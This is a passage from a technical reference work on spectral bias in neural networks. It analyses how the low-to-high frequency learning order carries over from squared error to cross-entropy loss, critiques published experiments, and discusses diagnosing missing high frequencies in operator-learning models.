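None of the experiments had more than two input variables. For MNIST, with $d = 784$ and a cutoff of $\omega_0 = \pi/2$, the factor $(\omega_0/\pi)^d$ is about $10^{-236}$. The density terms would have to offset this factor almost exactly, and nobody can estimate a density in 784 dimensions that accurately from 60,000 images.

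## Working out what carries over to cross-entropy loss

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, while almost all of the theory above assumes squared error. With two classes, one logit $z$ and a label $y$ of 0 or 1, the predicted probability of class 1 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the loss on one example is

$$\ell = \log(1+e^z) - yz.$$

Parts of the squared-error analysis apply to cross-entropy loss, mainly early in training. Later, they apply better to the probabilities than to the logits.

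### The part that splits and the part that mixes

Parseval's theorem has a version for products, which follows from orthogonality in the same way. On evenly spaced points,

$$\frac1n\sum_j y_jz_j = \sum_k \overline{\hat y_k}\,\hat z_k,$$

so the second term of the loss splits exactly by frequency. The first term does not, because $\log(1+e^z)$ bends the logit separately at every point, and bending a sum of waves mixes them. Its series expansion contains $z^4$, which mixes frequencies just as a fourth-power loss does.

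*Spectral Analysis for Semantic Segmentation* appears to get around this. In this paper, Chen, Chiu and Wu (2020) study networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image, and they write cross-entropy as an exact sum over frequencies:

$$L = \sum_\nu\sum_c b(-\nu,c)\,\big(y_p(\nu)-y(\nu,c)\big).$$

Here $b$ is the spectrum of the labels for class $c$, $y$ is the spectrum of the logits, and $y_p$ is the spectrum of $\log\sum_c e^{Y_c}$, where $Y_c$ is the logit for class $c$. These spectra are over image frequencies, but the algebra would be the same for response frequencies.

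The formula is correct, but its terms behave very differently from the $L(k)$ of squared error. The labels at each pixel sum to 1 over the classes, so their spectra sum to zero at every frequency except $\nu = 0$. The whole nonlinear term therefore counts towards frequency zero, even though it depends on the logits at all frequencies. The terms at other frequencies are products of the label and logit spectra, and they can be negative.

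Suppose the label is 1 where $\sin(x)$ is positive and 0 elsewhere, and the logit is $z = A\sin(x)$. With $A = 1$, the formula gives 0.754 at frequency 0 and −0.318 at frequency 1, for a loss of 0.436. With $A = 8$, it gives 2.61 and −2.55, for a loss of 0.07. The frequency 1 term grows in magnitude even though the fit improves, so that term does not measure an error.

Measurements by Chen and colleagues also show that the terms are not all positive. They computed how much the loss changes, as a fraction of its value, when the sum stops at a cutoff frequency. If every term were positive, this fraction could not exceed 1. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, it was 1.78 for one network and 2.00 for another at a cutoff of 8. At a cutoff of 64, it was below 0.02 for both networks on all three datasets. The small change at 64 supports their practical conclusion that coarse label maps lose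 little, but it does not show which frequencies a network learns first.

### Early training is squared error on the logits

Near $z = 0$, the nonlinear term is almost quadratic:

$$\log(1+e^z) = \log 2+\frac z2+\frac{z^2}{8}-\frac{z^4}{192}+\dots$$

Dropping the fourth power and completing the square gives

$$\ell \approx \frac18(z-a)^2+\log 2-\frac12, \qquad a = \begin{cases}+2 & \text{if } y=1\\ -2 & \text{if } y=0.\end{cases}$$

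A network whose logits start near zero therefore begins by minimising squared error towards targets of 2 and −2. Parseval's theorem applies to this approximate loss, and with a fixed kernel and evenly spread data on a circle, the error at frequency $k$ decays as $e^{-\lambda_kt/4}$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ are the same as under squared error, so the predicted order is the same too. (Time here follows the full gradient of the loss, without the factor ½ used for squared error.)

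With $C$ classes, the same expansion applies to the logits after we subtract their average at each input. The target becomes $C-1$ for the correct class and −1 for each of the others, and the decay becomes $e^{-\lambda_kt/C}$.

The approximation fails well before the logits reach these targets. At $z = 1$ it gives a probability of 0.75, close to the true value of 0.73. At $z = 2$ it gives 1, so its gradient vanishes, but the true probability is 0.88 and training continues to push the logit up.

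For the square-wave labels, the target $a$ contains a wave of frequency 1 with height $8/\pi \approx 2.55$. When the logit's wave has reached a height of 1, the approximate error has fallen by 39% at frequency 1 and, if $\lambda_3$ is a ninth of $\lambda_1$, by 5% at frequency 3. So the squared-error stage gives the low frequency a clear lead, but it ends before the network has finished learning either frequency.

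### The kernel still filters every update

The derivation of the neural tangent kernel needs only the chain rule, so it also works for cross-entropy. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is $p-y$, which takes the place of the residual:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -K(p-y).$$

*Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) gives an equivalent equation. *Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for many classes. In very wide networks, only the softmax, not the kernel, links the logits of different classes.

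On a circle with evenly spread data and a fixed kernel, the equation for each frequency is

$$\frac{d\hat z_k}{dt} = -\lambda_k(\hat p_k-\hat y_k).$$

This holds at every stage of training, including when the logits are large. If the probabilities are equally wrong at two frequencies, the logit changes faster at the one with the larger eigenvalue. In a wide ReLU network with biases, that is the lower frequency.

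The equation does not give a separate decay for each frequency, because $\hat p_k$ depends on the logit at all frequencies. Write $e = p-y$ for the probability error and $s = p(1-p)$ for the slope of the sigmoid. Then

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -s\,Ke, \qquad \frac{d\hat e_k}{dt} = -\sum_l \hat s_{k-l}\,\lambda_l\,\hat e_l.$$

At the start $s$ is ¼ everywhere, so only $\hat s_0$ is nonzero and the frequencies are independent. As the network becomes confident, $s$ shrinks at points away from the boundary between the classes. At $z = 4$ it is 0.018, a fourteenth of its value at the boundary. Because $s$ now varies with $x$, it couples the frequencies.

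Unevenly spread data have a similar effect, and the correspondence is exact for the logits' rate of change, $v = dz/dt$. Differentiating the kernel equation gives $dv/dt = -K(sv)$, which is the residual equation for data with density $s$. In this sense, training on cross-entropy is like training on data that gradually thin out wherever the network is already confident. For the logit $A\sin(x)$, the coefficient that links frequencies 1 and 3 is 6% of the average of $s$ at $A = 1$ and about 90% at $A = 8$.

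### Logits without a target

When labels are exactly 0 and 1, the logits have no finite target, so they can grow without limit if the network can separate the classes on the training data. Without a finite target, the logits have no target coefficients $\hat f_k$, and their relative error at a frequency is undefined. The relative error of the probabilities is still well defined, because their target is the label.

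Unlimited growth also undermines the assumption of a fixed kernel. Yu and colleagues prove that if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training points stays above a positive constant, the output tends to infinity at every training point. Some parameters must then also grow without limit, which changes the kernel. Their main theorem therefore gives a lower bound on the largest gap between the network's kernel and the infinite-width kernel during training. The bound does not depend on width, so widening the network cannot remove the gap.

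They illustrate the growth with six evenly spaced points on a circle, labelled 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Apart from a constant, these labels are a wave of frequency 3, the highest that six points can represent. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units on these points for 10,000 epochs, and its outputs kept growing at all six. On MNIST, with odd and even digits as the two classes, the kernel values they tracked also diverged over 100,000 epochs.

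However, the theorem is about training a network of fixed width for unlimited time. Over a fixed training time, the kernel of a wide enough network can stay close to its initial value, so the rates above can still describe early training.

How early changes in the kernel start to matter depends on the temperature $T$, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Agarwala and colleagues estimate that this time is proportional to $T/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was proportional to $T$, so the kernel would start to matter after about the same number of steps at any temperature. They conclude that this number is small. Fixed rates may therefore describe only a short part of training in a well-tuned classifier.

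*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) shows that either of two conditions keeps the kernel nearly constant throughout training. The loss can include a penalty $\tfrac\beta2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the initial parameters, or the labels can give every class a positive probability, as in label smoothing. In both cases, the difference between the network and its fixed-kernel version shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width.

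Label smoothing also gives the logits a target again. With labels of 0.05 and 0.95, the loss is smallest at $z = \pm2.94$, so the relative error of the logits is well defined. Near the end of training, $s$ is close to $0.05\times0.95 = 0.0475$ at every point in both classes, so the frequencies become independent again. Their errors then decay at the rate $0.0475\,\lambda_k$, about a fifth of the initial rate.

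The penalty has a different effect. Training stops when its pull balances the pull of the data, which for a network that starts with zero output means

$$\hat z_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\beta}(\hat y_k-\hat p_k).$$

For the same remaining error, frequencies with small eigenvalues contribute less to the final logit. So the preference for low frequencies affects the final classifier as well as the order of learning.

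### A small loss limits the error at every frequency

Let $q = |p-y|$ be the probability given to the wrong class. The loss on that example is $-\log(1-q)$, and it is never less than $2q^2$. The two are equal at $q = 0$, and their difference never falls as $q$ rises, because its derivative is

$$\frac{1}{1-q}-4q = \frac{(1-2q)^2}{1-q} \ge 0.$$

Averaging over evenly spaced data and applying Parseval's theorem to the probabilities gives

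$$\sum_k|\hat p_k-\hat y_k|^2 \le \frac L2.$$

A network with a small cross-entropy loss therefore has small probability errors at every frequency on the training grid. Since a real wave has coefficients of equal size at $k$ and $-k$, each has an error of at most $\sqrt L/2$.

Only a very small cross-entropy loss guarantees a good fit at high frequencies. The square-wave labels have coefficients of size $1/(\pi k)$ at odd frequencies $k$, so a relative error below 10% is certain at frequency 1 once the loss is below 0.004, but at frequency 5 only once it is below 0.00016. A small squared error does not similarly limit the cross-entropy, because one confident mistake among a thousand points adds at most 0.001 to the mean squared probability error but can add any amount to the cross-entropy.

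### One wave in the logit, many in the probability

The sigmoid alone can produce a low-to-high frequency order in the probabilities, even when the logit contains only one frequency. The calculation below is original to this reference work.

Take the square-wave labels again and a model whose logit can only be $A\sin(x)$. Its kernel has one nonzero eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. For small $A$, the expansion of the sigmoid is

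$$p = \frac12+\frac z4-\frac{z^3}{48}+\dots$$

Since $\sin^3(x) = \tfrac34\sin(x)-\tfrac14\sin(3x)$, the cubic term adds a wave of $(A^3/192)\sin(3x)$ to the probability. This wave has the same sign as the one in the labels. Higher powers add frequencies 5, 7 and so on. Summing all of them gives the fraction of the label's wave at an odd frequency $k$ that the probability already contains:

$$S_k(A) = \frac{2\pi k}{A}\sum_{m=0}^\infty\frac{e^{-k\mu_m}}{\cosh\mu_m}, \qquad \sinh\mu_m = \frac{(2m+1)\pi}{A}.$$

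The kernel equation determines how fast the wave grows:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{2\lambda_1}{\pi}\big(1-S_1(A)\big).$$

The table gives the fractions and the times at which $A$ reaches each value, with $\lambda_1 = 1$.

| $A$ | time | frequency 1 | frequency 3 | frequency 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 37% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 64% | 13% | 2% |
| 4 | 21 | 88% | 44% | 17% |
| 8 | 149 | 97% | 79% | 56% |

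All the waves are in phase with the labels, so the relative error is 100% minus the figure in the table. It falls first at frequency 1, then 3, then 5, as spectral bias predicts. But the logit only ever contains $\sin(x)$. The higher frequencies appear because the growing logit makes the transition between the classes steeper.

For large $A$, the probability contains half of the label's wave at frequency $k$ when $A$ is about $1.4k$. At large $A$, $A$ grows roughly as the cube root of time, so the time to reach this point grows roughly as $k^3$. This is a stronger dependence on frequency than the $k^2$ of a wide ReLU network under squared error, even though the model here learns only one wave.

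None of this is visible in the accuracy, because the model classifies every point away from the two jumps correctly as soon as $A$ is positive. An experiment that tracks only probabilities therefore cannot distinguish a network that adds high frequencies to its logit late in training from one that only scales up a smooth logit.

The sigmoid produces this order only if the logit is smooth. Suppose every logit on the training set is a free parameter that starts at zero. All of them move away from zero at the same speed, up or down according to the label, so the logit is a square wave with values $\pm h$. The probability is then a square wave too, and its relative error is $1-\tanh(h/2)$ at every frequency in the labels. As with squared error, the loss alone sets no order, and the bias toward a smooth logit has to come from the network.

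### Coupled modes in an exact model

In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) study a model where one can follow the coupling between modes under cross-entropy in detail. The model is a two-layer linear network in which each training example has its own freely adjustable feature vector. Its modes are patterns across classes, not response frequencies, so the results don't establish whether low frequencies come first. But they show how the softmax couples modes that would evolve separately under squared error.

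The number of classes must be a power of two, and the initial weights must follow the columns of a Hadamard matrix, a table of 1s and −1s with orthogonal columns. With four classes, the three patterns that matter are (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The softmax normally mixes patterns into new ones, but Garrod and colleagues prove that it preserves these. Only their strengths $a_1,a_2,a_3$ change during training.

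After rescaling time and the strengths, the first one follows

$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = a_1\,\frac{2\left(e^{-2(a_1+a_3)}+e^{-2(a_1+a_2)}\right)}{1+e^{-2(a_1+a_3)}+e^{-2(a_2+a_3)}+e^{-2(a_1+a_2)}}.$$

If all the strengths are small, this is close to $a_1(1-a_1)$, which does not involve the other two, just as under squared error. But the strengths soon stop being small. With all three at 0.1, the relative growth rate of the first is 0.89. If the first stays at 0.1 but the other two are at 1, the rate falls to 0.36. The first pattern grows more slowly because the other two already separate the classes, which reduces the remaining error.

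With eight or more classes, the coupling can make the relative strengths less equal for a while, though they always become equal eventually. The strengths grow without limit, but their growth slows exponentially, so an unfavourable start can keep the network near an unequal arrangement for a very long time. Small random initial weights tend to avoid this.

The model has only one hidden layer. According to *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026), no earlier work had applied this kind of analysis to deep networks trained with cross-entropy.

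### Published arguments for general losses

Xu (2018), in *Frequency Principle in Deep Learning with General Loss Functions*, argued that the frequency principle holds for any loss, including cross-entropy. The argument splits the gradient instead of the loss. For the logits of a two-class network on evenly spaced data, the split is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = \sum_k\overline{(\hat p_k-\hat y_k)}\,\frac{\partial\hat z_k}{\partial\theta}.$$

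This formula is exact, and an equivalent one holds for every differentiable loss. Xu then uses the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma to show that the terms go to zero as $k$ goes to infinity, and concludes that lower frequencies affect each parameter more.

The conclusion does not follow for two given frequencies. The two-parameter model that learns $\sin(3x)$ first under squared error is also a counterexample under cross-entropy. If the logit is $0.2\,a\sin(x)+b\sin(3x)$, the labels are a square wave, and $a$ and $b$ start at zero, then the frequency-3 wave initially grows about eight times as fast as the frequency-1 wave, although the labels contain three times as much of frequency 1. Xu also reported cross-entropy experiments in which networks learned low frequencies first, and these are better evidence than the lemma.

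The theorem of Luo and colleagues that limits the share of the output's change above a cutoff $K$ to $CK^{-m}$ has the rate of decay that Xu's argument lacks, and it covers some losses other than squared error. The loss must be a function $\ell$ of the output minus the target, and near zero error it must satisfy

$$\frac{\ell'(r)^2}{C} \le \ell(r) \le C\,r^2$$

for some constant $C$. The examples in the paper are powers of the error from the square upwards, and an experiment with the fourth power gave results similar to those for squared error.

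Cross-entropy with hard labels does not meet this condition. For a predicted probability $p$ and label $y$, the loss is $-\log(1-|p-y|)$, which is close to $|p-y|$ when the error is small. At an error of 0.01, the loss is about 100 times the squared error, and at 0.001 about 1,000 times, so no constant $C$ is large enough. Treating the logit as the output doesn't help, because the logit has no finite target from which to compute an error.

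The theorem also assumes that the parameters stay bounded for all time, which is doubtful when the logits can grow without limit. Its final-stage version requires parameters that give zero loss, and none exist with hard labels. Even for a loss that meets the condition, the theorem gives no bound for ReLU networks.

Part of the result can be rescued for smooth networks, although the theorem as stated doesn't include it. The proof for the initial stage uses the condition on $\ell$ only to keep the derivative of the loss under control. With cross-entropy that derivative is $p-y$, which never exceeds 1 in size. The same steps then give

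$$\frac{\|d\hat z/dt\|_{>K}}{\|d\hat z/dt\|} \le \frac{C'K^{-m}}{|\nabla_\theta L|}$$

up to any fixed time at which the gradient has not vanished, where the numerator includes only frequencies above $K$. The parameters cannot move infinitely far in a finite time, so the bound needs no extra assumption about them. For a tanh network, $m$ can be as large as desired. But the gradient shrinks as the logits grow, which weakens the bound, and like the squared-error version it limits only the far tail of the spectrum.

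Newer theorems with general-sounding titles do not fill the gap. In *A Unified Frequency Principle for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe their result as a model-agnostic law, and it covers both ordinary networks and ones that run on quantum circuits. But it assumes squared error, and it too bounds only the share of the change above a high cutoff. Wang and Gu's conditions do order pairs of finite frequencies, but their proof relies on each step being linear in the error, which is true for squared error but not for cross-entropy.

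## Checking the order in networks trained with cross-entropy

In published experiments, networks trained with cross-entropy fit the low frequencies of the class probabilities first. However, most of these experiments took the Fourier transform of only the softmax probabilities, which can show this order even when the logit grows in size without changing shape.

### A step function

Xu tested cross-entropy in 2018 on a target that is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 otherwise, sampled at 201 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The network had hidden layers of 400, 400, 200 and 100 units and two softmax outputs. The first output is a probability, and the peaks in its spectrum converged in a clear order from low to high frequency.

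Xu divided the error by the network's coefficient instead of the target's. If the output contains a fraction $s$ of the target's wave in the right phase, this gives $(1-s)/s$ instead of $1-s$. Both fall as $s$ rises, so this exaggerates the early errors but does not change the order.

A much simpler model gives the same order. Let the logit be $z = Ax$, where the slope $A$ is the only parameter. Training makes $A$ grow without limit, but the logit stays a straight line, so all its frequencies grow in exact proportion. The relative errors of the probability still fall in order (ignoring small effects of sampling):

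| slope $A$ | frequency 1 | frequency 3 | frequency 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 35% | 46% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 4% | 11% |

Here the order comes entirely from the probability getting steeper at zero. Xu's network may also have learned low frequencies first in its logit, but we can't tell from a spectrum of the probabilities.

### Digits and photographs

In the same paper, Xu trained a network with hidden layers of 400 and 200 units on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The probability of the first class again converged from low to high frequency along the first principal direction of the images.

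Xu and colleagues repeated this measurement in 2019 with a tanh network on MNIST and a convolutional ReLU network on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network reached 95.1% accuracy on the training images and 96.3% on new ones. The CIFAR-10 network reached 98% and 72%, so it overfitted badly. In both networks the low frequencies of the probabilities converged first, and they report similar results for other classes and directions. Each class had its own target of 0 or 1, so these results, unlike those of the earlier squared-error tests, do not depend on how the classes are numbered.

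In both datasets, most of the labels' power is at low frequencies, which makes the network likely to learn those frequencies first. Dividing by the target's coefficient corrects for the coefficient's size but not for sampling noise. With 10,000 images, a tenth of them in the class, random phases would still give a coefficient of about 0.003, or 3% of the coefficient at frequency zero. A network that fits a peak that small may be fitting individual images rather than a rapidly varying pattern.

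Xu and colleagues also applied their filtering method to two CIFAR-10 networks trained with cross-entropy. The method splits labels and outputs into a smooth part and a remainder. One network was a small convolutional network, and the other was VGG16, a standard 16-layer image classifier, trained from scratch. For every filter width they show, the error fell much faster in the smooth part than in the remainder.

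Part of that gap exists before training starts. An untrained classifier with small logits gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, which is already the average label. If $m$ is the mean squared length of the smoothed label vectors, the two relative errors start at

$$e_{\text{low}} = \sqrt{1-\frac{0.1}{m}}, \qquad e_{\text{high}} = 1.$$

With no smoothing, $m$ is 1 and $e_{\text{low}}$ starts at 0.95. With enough smoothing to bring $m$ down to 0.2, $e_{\text{low}}$ starts at 0.71. The evidence must therefore come from how fast each error falls from its starting value. Even then, a logit that grows without changing shape could produce the same difference.

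### Adding waves to the labels

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used two methods to measure response frequency in larger classifiers in 2021. The first extends Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with added waves to ten classes and cross-entropy. For an image $X$, it moves a share $S(X)$ of the correct class's probability to an even mixture of all ten classes, where

$$S(X) = \alpha\big(1+\sin(2\pi f(\|X\|-c))\big).$$

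Here $c$ is the average length $\|X\|$ over the dataset, and $f$ is the frequency. The researchers trained networks from scratch on these labels and tracked what they call noise fitting, the validation loss on clean labels minus the validation loss on labels with the wave. The minimum of this difference over training is higher for a network that fits the wave more readily.

All six CIFAR-10 networks fitted slow enough waves almost immediately but did not fit fast enough ones within 250 epochs. Three of the six failed to fit $f = 0.04$ (one cycle per 25 units of length). Wider networks fitted a given frequency more easily, and a stronger penalty on large weights delayed the fitting of high frequencies.

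This is better evidence about the network itself than the spectra of Xu and colleagues. The height $\alpha$ does not depend on the frequency, so the fast waves are as strong a target as the slow ones. Scaling up a slowly varying logit also cannot make it follow a fast wave.

The measure also depends directly on the logits, although Fridovich-Keil and colleagues define it as a difference of losses. Cross-entropy is linear in the labels, so most of the terms cancel:

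$$\text{noise fitting} = -\,\text{average of } S(X)\,\big(z_{\text{correct}}(X)-\bar z(X)\big),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the ten logits. Substituting the formula for $S$ splits this into two parts. One is $-\alpha$ times the correct logit's average lead over $\bar z$. The other is $-\alpha$ times the average of that lead multiplied by the sine wave, which measures how much of the wave the logits contain.

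The first part depends on the network's confidence and not on the wave, so comparisons between different networks are less reliable than comparisons between frequencies in one network. The method also requires a separate training run for each frequency, so it doesn't show the order in which a network learns the components of the real labels.

### Paths between images

Their second method leaves the labels unchanged. It blends one image gradually into another, evaluates the network at 50 to 100 evenly spaced points along the way, and takes the Fourier transform of each class's softmax probability. It then computes the fraction of the total coefficient size above a threshold frequency. For CIFAR-10, they used 2,000 paths between images of the same class and 9,000 between images of different classes. For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used 50,000 same-class paths and 1,000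 different-class paths.

During training on CIFAR-10, the high-frequency fraction rose along paths between classes but fell along paths within a class. So the networks did not shift from low to high frequencies along every path.

Across the six architectures, whose test accuracy ranged from 89.4% to 95.8%, the more accurate networks had higher frequencies along paths between classes and lower frequencies along paths within a class. More training data, better data augmentation and self-distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's predictions, had the same effect. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that networks that generalise better have higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near examples of each class.

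The gap widened during training in all ten ImageNet networks. The within-class fraction stayed level or fell in some, such as ResNet-50, but rose in the two CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. Most of the networks had higher frequencies within classes whose images vary more, but there was no clear link in the CoAtNets.

Growing confidence could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a two-class logit varies between 0.5 and 1.5 along a path within a class, so the probability varies between 0.62 and 0.82. If training multiplies the logit by 8, the probability varies only between 0.98 and 1 and is almost constant, although the logit still has the same shape.

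Spectral leakage adds to the problem on paths between classes, because different predictions at the two ends create an artificial jump. On a path of 100 points with a threshold of 0.05 cycles per point, a probability that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 has 31% of its total coefficient size above the threshold, while one that stays at 0 and jumps to 1 halfway has 27% (counting each frequency once and including frequency zero). The fraction therefore barely depends on how sharp the boundary is, but depends on whether the network classifies the two ends differently, which a more accurate network does more often.

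The separation between the two kinds of path is probably real, because it appears under so many training conditions. It is much less certain that the separation reflects the shape of the function the network learns rather than the network's confidence. It would help to settle this to take the logits along the same paths, subtract a straight line between the two ends, and compute the Fourier transform of what remains.

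### Logits and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the logits along short lines in random directions through the training images. They used logits rather than probabilities because multiplying the last layer's weights by a positive constant changes the shape of the probability spectrum, even though every predicted class stays the same. The logit spectrum changes only in size, so each frequency keeps the same share of the total power.

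In VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with partly shuffled labels, the logits gained low frequencies before high ones. Scaling up a logit does not change each frequency's share of it, so at least part of the low-to-high order was in the logits.

But the experiment gives no relative error, and the researchers do not name their loss, although cross-entropy is the usual choice for such networks.

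Accuracy also does not change when the logits grow, because in a two-class network it depends only on the sign of the logit. Rahaman and colleagues measured training accuracy in the cross-entropy version of their flower-curve experiment, where each set of labels came from thresholding a single sine wave with 50 to 400 cycles along the curve. Accuracy was higher on curves with more petals, which require lower frequencies in the plane. This supports a preference for low frequencies in the network itself. Basri and colleagues' results also support it, since learning time grew with frequency about as steeply under cross-entropy as under squared error.

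Neither result shows the order in which a network learns the frequencies of a single target within one training run. Recent work has not filled this gap. *Hypernym Bias* (2025), which studies how image classifiers learn hierarchical classes, gives two reasons why the frequency principle is hard to apply to these classifiers: high-dimensional Fourier transforms require a lot of computation, and the data has no natural order. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) tracks logits along paths between images, but it blends one band of image frequencies at a time, so it measures sensitivity to coarse and fine detail rather than response frequency.

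*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) still introduces spectral bias through networks trained on squared error. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the logit spectra of the same network trained with squared error and with cross-entropy.

### An experiment to separate the two causes

Such an experiment would take little compute with one input variable. It needs hard labels with equal power at every frequency, which a maximal-length sequence provides. Engineers use this repeating pattern of 0s and 1s as a test signal because its spectrum is flat. On 31 evenly spaced points around a circle, its Fourier coefficient has size 0.091 at every frequency from 1 to 15.

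Two copies of a wide ReLU network with bias terms would start from the same weights, chosen to give zero output, and train by plain gradient descent on all 31 points. One copy would use cross-entropy, and the other would use squared error multiplied by 1/8, with targets of 2 and −2. These choices give both losses the same gradient at zero output, so the first steps would be identical and any later difference would come from the loss.

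At regular intervals, the experimenter would transform both the logits and the probabilities of the cross-entropy network. Hard labels give the logits no finite target, so a suitable measure is the amount of the label's wave that the logit contains,

$$G_k = \text{real part of } \frac{\hat z_k}{\hat y_k}.$$

If the network had no spectral bias, as when every logit is a free parameter, $G_k$ would be the same at every frequency throughout training. If the kernel stays fixed, $G_5/G_3$ should instead start at 9/25, or 0.36, and rise as the network catches up at frequency 5. Comparing this ratio with the one in the squared-error network would show how much the choice of loss affects it.

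To find out how much sharpening contributes, an experimenter could scale the logits from late in training down to their average size at each earlier step, then apply the sigmoid. This gives the probabilities that growth in the logits alone would have produced. If their relative errors match the ones recorded during training, growth is enough to explain the order. If the recorded errors are larger at high frequencies, the network added those frequencies to its logit later. For the straight-line logit $z = Ax$, the match would be exact.

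A third run with labels of 0.05 and 0.95 would allow an ordinary relative error. It would also keep the kernel of a wide network nearly constant, as Plenk and colleagues proved, so the learning rates calculated from the initial kernel should hold throughout the run. If the order in the logits matched those rates in this run but not with hard labels, changes in the kernel would be the likely cause. All the runs would need a check on a finer grid, since frequencies 15 and 16 are indistinguishable on 31 points.

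The scaling test also works for image classifiers, and it requires no new training if someone has saved the network at several stages. For a classifier such as VGG16, the experimenter would scale the final logits to match each earlier stage, apply the softmax, and repeat the filtering measurement. Real labels would still have most of their power at low frequencies, so to compare frequencies with equal power, the experimenter could add several waves of equal height to the labels in a single run and measure how much of each wave the logits contain.

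## Finding why high frequencies are missing and restoring them

When a trained network reproduces the broad shape of its target but not the fine detail, the cause may be spectral bias, but two other problems can look much the same. The network may have a small error of equal size at every frequency, which only matters at frequencies where the target is weak, or the inputs may not determine the fine detail, in which case a blurred output has the lowest squared error. Each cause needs a different remedy, which may not help with the others.

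Much of the evidence comes from networks that output a whole field at once, such as a weather map. Those frequencies describe how values vary across positions within one output, so they are not response frequencies.

### Telling the causes apart

The relative error at a frequency cannot separate the causes, but two other numbers can. Averaged over many test examples, the amplitude ratio $A$ and the coherence $C$ are

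$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\langle|\hat h_k|^2\rangle}{\langle|\hat f_k|^2\rangle}}, \qquad C = \frac{\text{real part of }\langle\hat h_k\overline{\hat f_k}\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle|\hat h_k|^2\rangle\langle|\hat f_k|^2\rangle}}.$$

$A$ compares the strength of the wave in the output with its strength in the target. $C$ is a correlation, and equals 1 when the output's waves always have the right phase and the right relative heights. Expanding the square gives the relative error:

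$$\Delta_F(k)^2 = 1 + A^2 - 2AC.$$

All three cases in this table have a relative error of 0.8:

| Cause | $A$ | $C$ | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | 0.2 | 1 | high-frequency error keeps falling, after the low-frequency error has gone |
| Flat error floor | 1.28 | 0.78 | error falls at all frequencies together, or stops falling |
| Unpredictable detail | 0.6 | 0.6 | no improvement on new data |

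Suppose a network's error at some frequency is 0.8 times the target's amplitude. If the network started from zero and is learning slowly, it produces the correct wave at a fifth of the target's amplitude. If it has an error floor, it produces the full wave plus an unrelated error, so its output has too much power at that frequency. If the detail is unpredictable, the ratio of output amplitude to target amplitude equals the coherence between them, because that ratio minimizes squared error.

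More than one of these causes can be present in the same network. If the network's output is far from zero before training, it also adds power unrelated to the target, which makes slow learning look like an error floor early in training.

### A flat error under a falling target

In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay give a clear example of an error floor. They trained models to solve the Poisson equation, $-u'' = f$, on an interval with $u = 0$ at both ends. The models take the forcing $f$ at 128 grid points and output the solution $u$ at the same points. Solving the equation divides each wave $\sin(\pi kx)$ in the forcing by about $(\pi k)^2$, so the solution has much less fine detail than the forcing.

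They used two kinds of random forcing. White forcing has the same variance at every frequency, and smooth forcing has variance $k^{-4}$. The typical height of a wave in the solution therefore falls as $k^{-2}$ with white forcing and as $k^{-4}$ with smooth forcing. The five models were:

- a spectral operator with one adjustable multiplier for each of the first 32 sine waves
- a Fourier neural operator (FNO), which applies adjustable weights to the frequency components of its input
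- a linear FNO, with no activation functions
- a dense network with GELU activations, a smooth relative of the ReLU
- a deep linear dense network, which has several layers but no activation functions, so it amounts to a single matrix

All five models trained with Adam on squared error for 12,000 steps. Every step used newly generated forcings, so the models could not overfit a fixed training set.

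In the dense networks, the final error was nearly the same at every frequency above the lowest few, and the nonlinear FNO came close to this pattern. Because the target shrinks as frequency increases, a constant error means that the relative error grows as $k^4$ with smooth forcing and $k^2$ with white forcing. The measured relative errors followed these slopes.

With smooth forcing, the GELU network's root-mean-square error was $4.2\times10^{-5}$. The solution's typical amplitude at frequency $k$ is about $0.1/k^4$, which drops below that error at around $k = 7$. The absolute error at $k = 14$ is no larger than at $k = 7$, but it is about 16 times the solution's amplitude there, so a plot of relative errors would suggest severe spectral bias.

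The timing is also evidence against slow learning. At the frequencies where the error exceeded the target, the dense networks reached their final error level at essentially the same training step. In the FNOs, these times differed by up to a factor of ten.

The eigenvectors of the training kernel explain the flat shape. In the dense networks, each eigenvector is a mixture of sine waves from the whole spectrum. The patterns that the network learns slowly are therefore not high-frequency waves, and they leave about the same error at every frequency.

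The linear FNO with smooth forcing behaved in the opposite way. Its eigenvectors were single sine waves, and it did learn the high frequencies last. The cause was the data. For a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, Ainslie and colleagues show that the error in its response to wave $k$ decays as

$$e^{-\sigma_k^2 t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of that wave in the forcing. With smooth forcing, the model learns the tenth wave 10,000 times more slowly than the first, and with white forcing it learns them equally fast. The experiments agree: with white forcing the deep linear network reached the limit of machine precision, and the linear FNO was still improving at the end. So one remedy for slow learning is to put more high-frequency content into the training inputs.

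White forcing doesn't work for every model. The GELU network and the nonlinear FNO levelled off even with it, which suggests their nonlinearity is the cause. The spectral operator could not produce any wave above the 32nd, regardless of training.

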